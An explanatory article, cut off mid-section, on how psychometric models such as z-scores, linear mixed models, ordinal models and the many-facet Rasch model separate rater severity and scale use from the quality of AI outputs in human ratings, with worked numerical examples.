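# Modelling rater leniency and scale use in ordinal human ratings of AI outputs

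## What a rating says about the output and what it says about the rater

Developers and researchers judge much of what AI systems produce by asking people to rate it. A rater reads a single output (an answer, a summary or a whole conversation, for example) and picks one of a few ordered categories, often numbered from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Raters often score the same output on several criteria, such as accuracy and coherence. Developers use the ratings to compare models, train them and check whether they are safe.

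A rating depends on both the output and the person who gave it. Some people give 5s freely and others almost never do. Examiners had the same problem long ago with essays and speaking tests. Psychometrics, the statistics of measuring abilities and attitudes, has a family of models for separating the two influences, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to AI outputs.

### Quality, severity and scale use

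An *ordinal rating* is a grade from a set of ordered categories. A 4 ranks above a 3, but nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give the example of a rubric with the categories "Needs Improvement", "Satisfactory" and "Excellent", where the first step may well be bigger or smaller than the second. Psychometricians assume that a *latent quality*, written θ (theta), underlies the grades. It is the output's position on an unobserved continuum from worse to better.

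*Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) adopts a definition of rater effects as the part of the variation in grades that is systematically associated with the rater and not with the thing rated. Because these effects are systematic, they don't shrink as ratings accumulate, unlike the noise from a rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button.

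*Severity* is a rater's tendency to grade outputs lower than other raters would grade outputs of equal latent quality, and *leniency* is the opposite. *Scale use* is how a rater spreads grades over the categories, apart from severity. A rater with *centrality* favours the middle categories (only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, say), while one with *extremity* favours the ends. Older psychometric lists of rater effects are longer. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) adds randomness, halo (when an impression on one criterion influences the grades on the others) and severity that changes with who or what the rater is judging.

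Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, define severity as lowering a rater's average, and centrality as narrowing the spread of their ratings, by more than the performances would explain. A rater who happened to get poor outputs can therefore have a low average without being severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) found a similar ambiguity in AI data in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, where 15 trained raters graded machine-written and human-written news summaries from 1 to 7. Most of them rarely used the low categories and gave many 7s, either because the summaries were good or because the raters could not tell good from very good. Severity is also relative. Eckes and Jin (2021) define it by comparison with a group of raters or with benchmark grades, and it has no meaning without one of these.

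When several people grade the same outputs, differences between their average scores cannot come from the outputs. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four raters scored the product proposals of 148 teams, most of which had worked with a language model. The raters' mean creativity scores ran from 3.05 to 5.36. Their spreads also differed, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the rater's own mean) of 1.24 for the harshest rater and 0.74 for another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps overall among three psychiatrists who graded 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts on five-point scales, with means of 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. But on one criterion, how clearly the response marked its own limits as an AI, one psychiatrist averaged 3.82 and another 2.13, and the second gave a 2 to 92%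 of the responses. The second psychiatrist's ratings were narrowly spread and well below the middle of the scale, so neither "severe" nor "central" fully describes them.

### A continuum cut into categories

Most of the models represent latent quality as a line running from poor outputs to good ones. A five-category scale needs four *cut-points*, which divide the line into five stretches, and a rater gives each output the category of the stretch in which it lies. Two raters can agree exactly on where an output lies and still rate it differently because their cut-points are in different places.

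A severe rater has every cut-point further to the right, so an output must be better to earn any given grade. Centrality moves the boundaries in opposite directions. As Jin and Eckes explain it, the lower boundaries drop and the upper ones rise, so that the middle categories take in a wide range of quality. Four invented raters and two invented outputs show the difference:

| Rater | Cut-points | Grade for an output at 1.5 | Grade for an output at −1.5 |
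|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Severe (every cut-point 1 higher) | −1, 0, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Central (cut-points twice as far out) | −4, −2, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Extreme (cut-points half as far out) | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 5 | 1 |

The severe rater and the central rater both give the first output a 3, so we can tell them apart only by their grades on the second output.

Raters are not perfectly consistent, and may grade the same borderline output 3 on Monday and 4 on Friday. The models therefore use probabilities, and define a cut-point as the latent value at which an output has a probability of one half of getting a given grade or higher. (Rasch models define their boundaries slightly differently, by comparing two neighbouring categories.) The unit of distance along the latent scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that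 something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An output one logit above a cut-point has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of getting a grade above that cut-point, or a probability of 0.73.

Rater severity has the same unit as output quality, so differences in the two can be compared directly. Niu and colleagues studied five raters who had judged the safety of 100 chatbot conversations by answering "no", "unsure" or "yes" to questions about harm. They estimated that the raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits. By this estimate, the least severe rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories were about twelve times those of the most severe rater. In these models, "severe" means inclined towards low numbers. Low numbers here meant no harm, so the most "severe" rater reported the least harm.

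The same distance in logits can correspond to different numbers of points on the rating scale. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from the manual of a widely used program for such models, describes the relation between grades and latent positions as non-linear. For example, a difference in raters' severity affects the grades of very good or very bad outputs less than those of middling ones, since even severe raters give a superb output a 5.

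### How the weaker model can come out ahead

Differences between raters do their damage when the raters have not all graded the same things. Suppose a lenient rater, L, gives the outputs of model A an average of 4 and those of model B an average of 3.5. A severe rater, S, gives them 3 and 2.5. Both put A half a point ahead. Now let S supply 80% of A's ratings, and L supply 80% of B's:

- model A: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2
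- model B: 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.3

B has the higher average rating, although both raters prefer A. A's real advantage is 0.5 points. But L is one point more lenient than S and gave 20% of A's ratings and 80% of B's, which lowers A's average relative to B's by 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 points. A therefore trails by 0.1. For a half-point advantage, the order flips only if the imbalance exceeds 50 percentage points, which is a lopsided design. If A were only 0.1 points better, an imbalance of more than 10 percentage points would flip it.

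Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would not help, because the averages would only converge on 3.2 and 3.3. Having every rater grade every output does help, since A then averages 3.5 and B 3.0. Huang and colleagues used this design and report that correcting for severity left their team scores unchanged, even with more than two points between the harshest and the most lenient rater. Randomly assigning raters to outputs should have a similar effect on average. Song and colleagues note that analysts who average or sum ratings rely on this, but that assignment in practice is seldom random enough to remove the effect of severity completely. Without either design, analysts have to estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it, which requires enough overlap between raters and outputs (*linkage*) to compare the raters.

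### Why agreement statistics don't settle it

Researchers usually check raters with an agreement statistic. Percent agreement is the share of outputs that two raters put in the same category. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within outputs with the disagreement expected if all the grades were shuffled, and it works with any number of raters and with missing grades. Correlation measures whether two raters' grades rise and fall together, so a constant gap between them does not affect it.

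Take L and S again and let both grade the same four outputs, S always exactly one point lower. The only thing that differs between the two columns below is how much the outputs vary. (Kappa here has quadratic weights, and alpha treats the categories as evenly spaced.)

| Statistic | Varied outputs (L: 5, 4, 3, 2; S: 4, 3, 2, 1) | Similar outputs (L: 4, 4, 4, 3; S: 3, 3, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 0% |
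| Weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The raters behave the same way in both columns, but alpha falls from 0.71 to zero while the correlation stays perfect. A reader couldn't tell from any of these figures that S grades one point lower than L.

This is roughly what happened in Huang and colleagues' study. Alpha for their creativity scores was 0.03, which looks like four people grading at random. But the correlations between the raters' team scores were between 0.35 and 0.55, so the raters agreed a fair amount about which teams had done well, and all four rated teams with early access to the language model above teams with late access. Alpha was low mostly because the raters differed in severity, and those differences cancelled out in the study's design.

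A large constant gap between raters whose grades barely vary is enough to make alpha negative, even if no raters order the responses in opposite ways. Jafari and colleagues report an alpha of −0.203 for the criterion on which one psychiatrist gave nearly everything a 2. They take it to mean that when one rater scored high the others scored low, but the alpha alone doesn't show this. Their intraclass correlation for the same criterion, roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from the responses themselves, is 0.087. It could not be positive if the raters had, on average, ordered the responses in opposite ways.

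Skewed grades also make rater agreement harder to interpret. For the news summaries, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50 and attributed the low values to the concentration of grades near 7. Factual accuracy had 68.5% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.50, while content coverage had much lower exact agreement but almost the same kappa, 0.48. How the two criteria compare in rater consistency therefore depends on the statistic used.

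High agreement does not show that ratings are sound either, because raters who share a bias agree with one another, as Niu and colleagues point out. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models grade social-media comments for hatefulness, and alpha reached 0.758 on the question about violence. But when they fitted a Rasch model to the same grades, the boundaries between that question's categories came out in the wrong order, a sign that the five categories were not working as five successive steps. The same reasoning applies to human raters.

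Correlation is a reasonable guide when only the order of the outputs matters and the same raters grade them all. It is not when the grade itself has consequences, as it does when there is a pass mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that mark essays, argues that a marker's severity determines which pupils pass, however well two markers agree on the ranking. The same problem would arise if a model needed a minimum safety score to be released.

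Agreement statistics don't change the grades, so B still leads 3.3 to 3.2 even if an evaluator reports that L's and S's ratings correlate perfectly.

### Where the approaches part

Averaging treats the steps between categories as equal, so anyone who wants to improve on the raw average first has to decide whether the spacing matters. In the safety ratings that Niu and colleagues analysed, "unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so it is hard to believe that "no", "unsure" and "yes" are equally spaced. It is less clear whether uneven spacing would change which of two models is judged better.

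If raters differ only in severity, one number per rater can describe how far each is shifted along the line. But if they also space their cut-points differently, as the unequal spreads in the creativity scores suggest, each rater needs a separate set of cut-points, and a rater who has graded thirty outputs provides little data for estimating them.

Some models assume that every output has a true rating, which raters report more or less accurately. Song and colleagues describe one such model, in which the "ideal rating" is the grade that an expert free of all rater effects would give. The Winsteps manual instead describes the rater as an independent expert, not a "scoring machine". On that view, two competent people may give different grades without either making a mistake.

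The hardest disagreement is over whether the differences are error at all. The psychiatrist who gave all those 2s told the interviewers that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague with the higher average was content if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues regard these as two defensible clinical standards. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that each rater perceives the harm level of an output in their own way and then turns that perception into a score, with no common scale linking one rater's perceptions to another's. If they are right, correcting for severity removes a nuisance but also overrules some of the raters on what counts as harm.

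## The case for averaging ratings or standardising each rater

Averaging uses every rater's grades without adjusting them. It requires no special software, and anyone who has the grades can check the result. Unlike a position on a latent scale, a model's average has a plain meaning. It is the mean grade that raters like these give the model's outputs, in the units they used.

Differences in rater leniency need not bias comparisons between models if outputs are assigned to raters at random or every rater grades every output. Raters can also grade only some of the outputs, as long as each grades as many from model A as from model B. A harsh rater then lowers both models' averages by the same amount.

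*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of machine translation, had professional raters mark the errors in each translated segment. Each error added penalty points, so a perfect translation scored 0. The study used a balanced design, in which all raters had roughly the same amount of work and the same number of segments from each translation system. Raters' average penalties still differed from the overall mean by up to 20% for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English, but because of the design, these differences affected all the systems alike.

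### Standardising each rater

Balance does not give raters an equal say. A rater who deducts twice as many points for everything also puts twice the distance between a good translation and a bad one, and so has more influence on the final ranking. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes several remedies. One is to multiply each rater's scores by a constant, so that all raters end up with the same mean. Another is the *z-score*, which equalises the raters' spreads as well:

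z = (x − m) / s

Here x is a grade, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the grades this rater gave. A z-score of 1 means that the rater graded the output one standard deviation above their average. The evaluator then averages the z-scores for each system.

Machine translation researchers have long used z-scores. *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation* (2021) took them from the protocol of WMT, the field's annual competition, and also shuffled the outputs so that each rater judged about the same number of translations from each system. This is the best version of the method, because raters who have seen similar material should have similar means, so any remaining difference probably comes from the raters themselves. Researchers still use z-scores, for experts' error scores in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*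 (2025) and for crowd workers' ratings in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025).

*ELQA* (2022) applied z-scores to grades from 1 to 5 for answers to questions about English, on the grounds that some raters are more generous than others even when they agree on which system is best. But its raters saw an answer from each of the five sources for every question, so differences in generosity would have cancelled out when the sources' raw averages were compared. The z-scores could only change how much weight each rater carried.

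However, a rater's mean also depends on which outputs they rated. Suppose one rater gives three outputs 4, 5 and 5, and another gives three different outputs 1, 2 and 2. The means are 4.67 and 1.67, but both standard deviations are 0.47 and both sets of z-scores are −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. Standardising is appropriate if the outputs were equally good and the first rater was lenient and the second severe. But if the first rater saw good outputs and the second saw poor ones, it removes the difference in quality, which is the most important information in the data. The six grades alone can't show which explanation is correct.

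The standard deviation has the same weakness. A rater who sees both very good and very bad outputs will have a wide spread of ratings, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks real differences. If a rater's outputs were all much alike, the division exaggerates small differences. A rater who gave every output a 4 has a standard deviation of zero, so their z-scores are undefined.

Standardising can rank the models correctly but still misestimate the difference between them. In the earlier example of the lenient rater L and the severe rater S, subtracting each rater's mean puts model A back in front, but by 0.32 points instead of the true 0.5. L rated mostly the weaker model's outputs and S mostly the stronger one's, so subtracting their means removes part of the difference between the models along with the difference between the raters.

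In real data it is hard to tell whether raw averages or standardised scores give the more accurate ranking. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* ranked translation systems by raw averages and by z-scores, and the two rankings differed, more so when the task included audio. A human translation came last by z-score both with and without audio, although ideally it should have come first. Standardising can reduce differences in raters' leniency and scale use, but it can't correct for raters who fail to recognise a good translation.

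### A linear model with a term for each rater

A *linear mixed model* still treats the grades as numbers, but it estimates the raters and the AI models together. A simple version is:

grade = overall mean + effect of the AI model + rater's shift + output's shift + noise

A rater's shift, or random intercept, is the number of points the rater adds to or takes off every grade. The statistical model assumes that these shifts follow a bell curve around zero, so it pulls each rater's estimated shift towards zero, more strongly when the rater has given few grades. This *partial pooling* keeps one odd batch of grades from making a rater look extreme.

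For L and S, a half-point advantage for A and a one-point gap between the raters reproduce all four of their averages exactly. The mixed model's estimate of A's lead should therefore be very close to 0.5, whereas z-scores would underestimate it. With the grades 4, 5, 5 and 1, 2, 2, the model uses other raters' grades for the same outputs to estimate how much of the three-point gap comes from the raters and how much from the outputs. If nobody else graded those outputs, the estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption.

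Linear models are also more convenient to fit. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems made of several components, recommends an ordinal model for ordinal ratings, but Python has no standard program for fitting the mixed version. The framework has to pass the data to the statistical language R for that, whereas it fits the linear model directly. It also reports the linear model alongside the ordinal one to give approximate effect sizes that can be compared across studies.

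The linear model gives each rater a single shift across the whole scale, so it can represent a severe rater but not one who favours the middle or the ends of the scale. Like the average, it also assumes that the difference between 2 and 3 is the same as the difference between 4 and 5.

### Does the spacing matter?

Syiem and Velloso (2026) object to that assumption in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, pointing out that we could relabel 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. Relabelling can change how averages compare, though. Two 3s have the same average as a 2 and a 4 under the usual labels, but with the new ones the first pair averages 7 and the second averages 9.

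Defenders of treating ratings as numbers reply that it rarely does harm in practice. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* describes the best-known defence, by the medical education researcher Geoff Norman. He used real and simulated data to argue that tests built on averages, such as the t-test, work with ordinal ratings and are generally more robust than tests that use only ranks. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) adds that the assumptions behind such tests rarely include a level of measurement. On this view, researchers would do better to check the assumptions a test does make than to follow the psychologist S. S. Stevens's list of permitted statistics for each kind of scale.

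These replies are good but limited. A t-test can reliably show whether two average grades differ, but it does not show whether those averages put two AI models in the same order as their latent quality.

*Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) argues against ordinal models. It concerns factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind the answers to many questions, but much of the argument also applies to ratings. Simulations that favour ordinal models usually generate their data from an ordinal model, which gives that model an advantage. One could as easily simulate data that suit the numeric treatment, and the ordinal model would then do badly. Ordinal models also assume that latent quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and real data probably violate that assumption about as often as they violate the numeric treatment's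 assumption of equal steps.

An ordinal model derives the distances between categories from how often raters use each one and from an assumed curve. Syiem and Velloso explain this with proportions. If 10% of grades are 1s, the first cut-point lies at −1.28, because 10% of a standard bell curve falls below that value. If another 15% are 2s, the second cut-point lies at −0.67. (In practice the software estimates the cut-points and the other effects together.) According to the 2020 paper, such distances are as implausible as equal ones, and with three to six categories numeric treatment is "as defensible" as ordinal treatment. This seems right about the burden of proof, but it is a judgement about factor analysis and does not show that averages rank AI models correctly.

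### False alarms, misses and inversions

The main case against averages comes from the psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke. According to the online tutorial *Ordinal Models*, they surveyed 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data, and all of them treated the categories as evenly spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), as summarised by Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), warned that an analysis of averages may show a difference where latent quality does not differ (a false alarm), fail to detect a real one (a miss) or get the direction wrong (an inversion). Averaging several questions together does not prevent these errors.

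One made-up example can produce all of these. The cut-points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and latent quality follows a normal distribution. Model A is consistent, with a latent mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its average rating is 1 plus the probability of passing each cut-point, which gives 1 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.98 + 0.50 = 4.48. Model B is erratic, with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives its average rating for three possible latent means.

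| B's latent mean (A's is 1.5) | B's average rating (A's is 4.48) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.97 | False alarm: A leads, though the latent means are equal |
| 1.8 | 4.13 | Inversion: A leads, though B's latent mean is higher |
| 2.6 | 4.48 | Miss: the averages tie, though B's latent mean is much higher |

In the middle row, B gets more 5s than A (56% against 50%), but it also gets a 1 or a 2 on one output in eight, which A almost never does. B loses several points on each of its worst outputs, and its best ones can't score above 5.

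The unequal spread causes this. If B had a latent mean of 1.8 and the same standard deviation as A, 0.5, its average rating would be 4.72, higher than A's. When two models have the same bell shape and equal spreads, the one with the higher latent mean is more likely to pass each cut-point, so its average rating is higher wherever the cut-points lie. Uneven steps between categories therefore cannot by themselves reverse the order of two such models if the same raters grade both.

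Average ratings can still distort the size of a difference. With the same cut-points and a standard deviation of 1, raising a model's latent mean from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.48 to its average rating, but raising it from 2 to 2.5 adds only 0.20. An evaluator who compared only the gains in average rating would conclude that a new training method helps weak models more than strong ones, even though it helps both equally on the latent scale.

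In *Ordinal Models*, a t-test put one film 0.14 ahead of another, while an ordinal model put it 0.2 behind on the latent scale. The author admits to cherry-picking the pair, so it doesn't show how often real ratings go wrong like this. *Development of the SWB-HL*, on a well-being questionnaire for older adults with hearing loss, gives less selective evidence. It used Liddell and Kruschke's code to analyse 173 people's answers to 18 questions, and the questions' means under the metric and ordinal models correlated at 0.92. With a correlation that high, the two rankings should mostly agree, though questions ranked next to each other may well swap places.

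We cannot tell whether two models' latent spreads differ just by comparing the standard deviations of their grades, because the scale limits how large the standard deviation can be at a given average. *Under my umbrella* makes this point about rating scales in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 3 allows a standard deviation of up to 2, but an average of 4.9 allows no more than 0.62.

### Is the latent mean the right target?

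The middle row is an inversion only if the latent mean is what we want to know. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, most people would choose A, because B fails badly in one of every eight answers. Someone who asks for ten slogans and keeps the best might prefer B. The average rating is higher for A, which happens to be the right choice for medical advice.

B's higher latent mean also depends on the assumed bell curve. Every output beyond the last cut-point gets a 5, however far beyond it is, so the distance has to be inferred from that curve. If all of B's 5s lay only just past 1.5, its latent mean would fall from 1.8 to about 0.8 with the same grades.

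Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that comparing two averages makes sense only if one set of ratings *stochastically dominates* the other, meaning that at every point on the scale, it has at least as large a share of ratings at or above that point. In their invented example, 100 marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". The students have the higher average (3.62 against 2.75 if we number the answers from 1 to 5), but 30 marines and only 20 students answer "always", so neither group dominates the other. The same is true of models A and B, because B gets more 5s and also more 1s.

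Dominance has the advantage of not depending on the shape of the latent curve or the spacing of the categories. Schnuerch and colleagues propose testing for it before comparing averages of any kind. Where dominance does not hold, an evaluator would do better to report the share of outputs in each category than to argue over which mean is correct.

### What recent work on AI ratings adds

The 2026 arguments for ordinal models are stronger in principle than in evidence. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 527 tests they could classify, 319 treated ordinal ratings as evenly spaced numbers. These included 154 tests that researchers often choose in order to avoid such assumptions, like the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts paired grades before ranking them. Only ten analyses used the ordinal models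 that Syiem and Velloso recommend. The review usefully shows how common it is to treat ratings as evenly spaced, but it cites Liddell and Kruschke for the claim that doing so leads to errors.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) claims that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced "produces systematic inversions" in language model evaluation. It again cites Liddell and Kruschke for this and does not test the claim separately. Its data are GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, with no human raters. Adjusting for judges' biases changed the order of about one pair of models in ten (a rank correlation of 0.80 with the unadjusted ranking). But those adjustments were for the position and length of responses and for a judge's preference for its own developer's models, not for the spacing of grades. The position effect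 is also less certain than the paper suggests, because its interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. In the paper's simulations, a combined model recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than simple averages did, but it both corrected for judges and treated scores as ordinal, so we can't tell which change helped.

Studies that analyse the same human ratings with both linear and ordinal models are more informative, and they mostly favour the relaxed view. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people graded from 1 to 5 how well short labels fitted a concept. In the linear model, machine-written labels scored 0.47 points higher than human-written ones (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). In the ordinal model, their odds of a higher grade were 2.38 times those of the human-written labels (1.23 to 4.01). The direction is the same, though the ordinal interval comes relatively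 closer to no difference. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), on how the stated source of a comment affects judgements of its logic, reached the same conclusions with ordinal models. So did *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), in which experts rated simulated counselling sessions between AI systems.

*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) reran three linear analyses of caption ratings as ordinal ones. It gives a reason to expect the two kinds of analysis to agree, noting that the grades had little skew and did not pile up at either end of the scale. In a data set whose grades lay near the middle of the scale, *Under my umbrella* found that linear and ordinal estimates varied about equally across replications.

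But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The ordinal models, as the papers describe them, shift each condition along the latent scale but give them all the same spread, and unequal spread caused the inversion. Like the averages, a standard ordinal model with a logistic curve would put A ahead of B, because its estimate favours the AI model whose grades tend to rank higher. If we paired their outputs at random, A would get the higher grade in 35% of pairs and B in 28%, with ties in the rest. A proper test would let each AI model have its own spread and use grades that cluster at one end of the scale, as the news-summary grades did near 7.

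## One shared scale with a severity for each rater: the Rasch approach

A linear mixed model gives each rater a shift in points. The *many-facet Rasch model* instead gives each rater a shift in logits along the latent scale, so it doesn't have to treat the steps between categories as equal. Most of its users have been examiners. Winsteps counted about 500 serious uses of its program in 2009, most of them in medicine, where raters act as independent experts and candidates' careers depend on passing.

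The model describes the choice between two neighbouring categories, k − 1 and k:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that a rater picks category k rather than the one just below it. On the right side:

- θ is the latent quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. If raters award high grades for accuracy less readily than for fluency, accuracy has the higher δ.
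- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τ_k is the threshold between the two categories. When θ − δ − ρ equals τ_k, they are equally likely.

No term in the model depends on a particular pairing of rater and output. A rater with a severity of 0.5 is half a logit harsher than a rater at zero on every output and every criterion.

In 1960 Georg Rasch modelled the log odds of a correct test answer as the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. David Andrich (1978) added thresholds, which extended the model to ordered categories, and John Michael Linacre (1989) added the rater. Each kind of influence on a rating (outputs, criteria, raters) is called a *facet*. In the simplest version, the *rating scale* model, all criteria have the same thresholds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this version to grades of summaries, separately for human raters and language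 models. The *partial credit* version gives each criterion its own thresholds, but as Niu and colleagues note, all raters still share them.

### A worked example

For example, suppose a scale has four categories, scored 0 to 3, with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. An output has θ = 0.5, and the criterion has δ = 0. For a lenient rater with ρ = −1, θ − δ − ρ is 1.5. Subtracting each threshold in turn gives log odds of 2.5 for a score of 1 over 0, 1.5 for 2 over 1, and 0.5 for 3 over 2.

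To turn these into probabilities, we give category 0 a weight of 1, then multiply by e^2.5, e^1.5 and e^0.5 in turn to get the weight of each next category. The four weights are 1, 12.2, 54.6 and 90.0. Dividing each by their sum, 157.8, gives the first row of the table.

| Rater | ρ | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 2.48 |
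| Neutral | 0 | 5.8% | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 1.88 |
| Severe | +1 | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 5.8% | 1.12 |

The lenient and severe raters are 1.37 points apart on this output, although they agree about its quality. On an excellent output at θ = 4, the same two raters would be only 0.11 points apart. A mixed model cannot represent this change in the gap because it gives each rater a fixed shift in points.

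### Why its defenders want nothing looser

The Rasch model is deliberately restrictive, and its defenders give three reasons for keeping it that way.

If we know which raters and criteria contributed to an output's raw total, the total contains all the information that the grades provide about its quality, θ. In the example, the weight of a grade x is e^(x(θ − δ − ρ)) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the thresholds. When we multiply the probabilities of all the grades an output received, the only factor that involves both θ and the grades is e^(θ × total). The total is therefore a *sufficient statistic* for θ. Grades of 3, 1 and 2 from three raters lead to the same estimate as 1, 3 and 2 from the same three.

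If every rater grades every output on every criterion, the Rasch model ranks the outputs exactly as their raw averages do. Adjusting for severity can change the order only when outputs had different raters.

Another reason is that comparisons between outputs don't depend on which raters made them. Suppose a rater can only pass or fail an output, and output A is one logit better than output B. A lenient rater passes both more often than a severe one does. But when a rater passes one and fails the other, the odds that A is the one that passed are e^(θ_A − ρ) / e^(θ_B − ρ). The rater's severity, ρ, cancels out, leaving e^1, or about 2.7 to 1, for every rater.

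Less constrained models lose this property. Many add a slope to each criterion or rater, so some raters react more sharply than others to differences in quality. With a slope of a, the odds in the example become e^a, which varies by rater. Slopes also make the raters' curves cross. If two raters have the same severity, the one with the steeper slope is kinder to good outputs and harsher on bad ones, so neither is more lenient across all outputs. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, rejected models with slopes for survey questions on these grounds. They wanted a scale on which researchers could later place new texts, new raters and better questions without changing the meaning of a score.

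The last reason concerns how to handle data that don't fit the model. Statisticians usually look for a model that explains their data. The Winsteps manual describes Rasch methodology as the opposite, because it treats grades that don't fit the model as a distorted picture of the latent variable. The distortion may be informative (the students were bored, or the scoring key had a mistake), but the remedy is to fix the test rather than add a parameter to the model. Sachdeva and Boudol likewise treat poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or what researchers are trying to measure.

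### Estimating the severities

Facets, Linacre's program, uses *joint maximum likelihood*. It starts from rough values, calculates the expected total for each output, criterion and rater, and compares these with the actual totals. Suppose a rater gave ten outputs at θ = 0.5 a total of 11. A neutral rater would give them about 19, so the program raises this rater's severity until the expected total falls to 11, at a ρ of about 1. In practice θ is also unknown, so the program adjusts the values for outputs and criteria in the same way, adjusts the thresholds to match the number of grades in each category, and repeats the process until the expected figures agree with the actual ones.

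The zero point is arbitrary, because adding one logit to every output's quality and every rater's severity would leave the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero, but they can set a particular rater's severity to zero instead. Eckes (2020), in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, did this with an expert rater, one of ten who marked short answers in a German listening test as right or wrong. The other nine had severities between −0.02 and 0.26 logits. That range is narrow compared with the 2.49 logits between the safety raters in Niu and colleagues' study, as one would hope when raters work from a list of correct answers.

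This method doesn't assume that severities follow a bell curve, and it doesn't pull them towards the average as partial pooling does, so its estimates for raters who gave few grades are noisy. If a rater gives everything the top grade, maximum likelihood alone cannot produce a finite estimate of their severity, because a lower severity always fits a little better.

### Infit and outfit

Severity estimates are useful only if the raters behave roughly as the model predicts. The usual check compares each grade with its expected value. The severe rater in the table has an expected grade of 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.86. If this rater gives the output a 3, the grade is 1.88 points, or 2.2 standard deviations, above its expected value. The square of that standardized difference is 4.8, whereas these squares should average 1 if the grades fit the model.

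*Outfit* is the plain average of these squared, standardised surprises over all of a rater's grades. *Infit* is the sum of the squared surprises, measured in points, divided by the sum of the variances the model predicts. Both should be near 1. Eckes explains that infit is sensitive to surprises where the rater and the output are close together on the scale, and outfit to surprises where they are far apart.

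Outfit and infit can differ greatly. Suppose the severe rater gives 20 grades. Nineteen are for outputs like the one above and vary exactly as predicted, but the rater also gives a 3 by mistake to a very poor output at θ = −3. The expected grade there is 0.05, so the mistake adds about 180 to the outfit sum. Outfit comes to 9.9, while infit is only 1.6. An analyst who looked at outfit alone might dismiss a good rater for one mistake.

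A fit value above 1 means that a rater's grades are noisier than the model predicts, and a value below 1 means that they are too predictable, for example because the rater mostly uses a few categories. There is no natural cut-off. Kennedy and colleagues accepted 0.7 to 1.3 for survey questions but 0.37 to 1.9 for crowd workers, and Eckes used limits of 0.90 and 1.10. Fit is also relative to the pool of raters. If all the raters are equally careless, the estimated positions of the outputs bunch together and fit stays close to 1, so good fit can't show that the group as a whole rates well.

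### Thresholds in the wrong order

When each threshold is higher than the one before, every grade is the most likely one over some range of the scale. For the neutral rater in the example, the most likely grade is 1 between −1 and 0, and 2 between 0 and 1.

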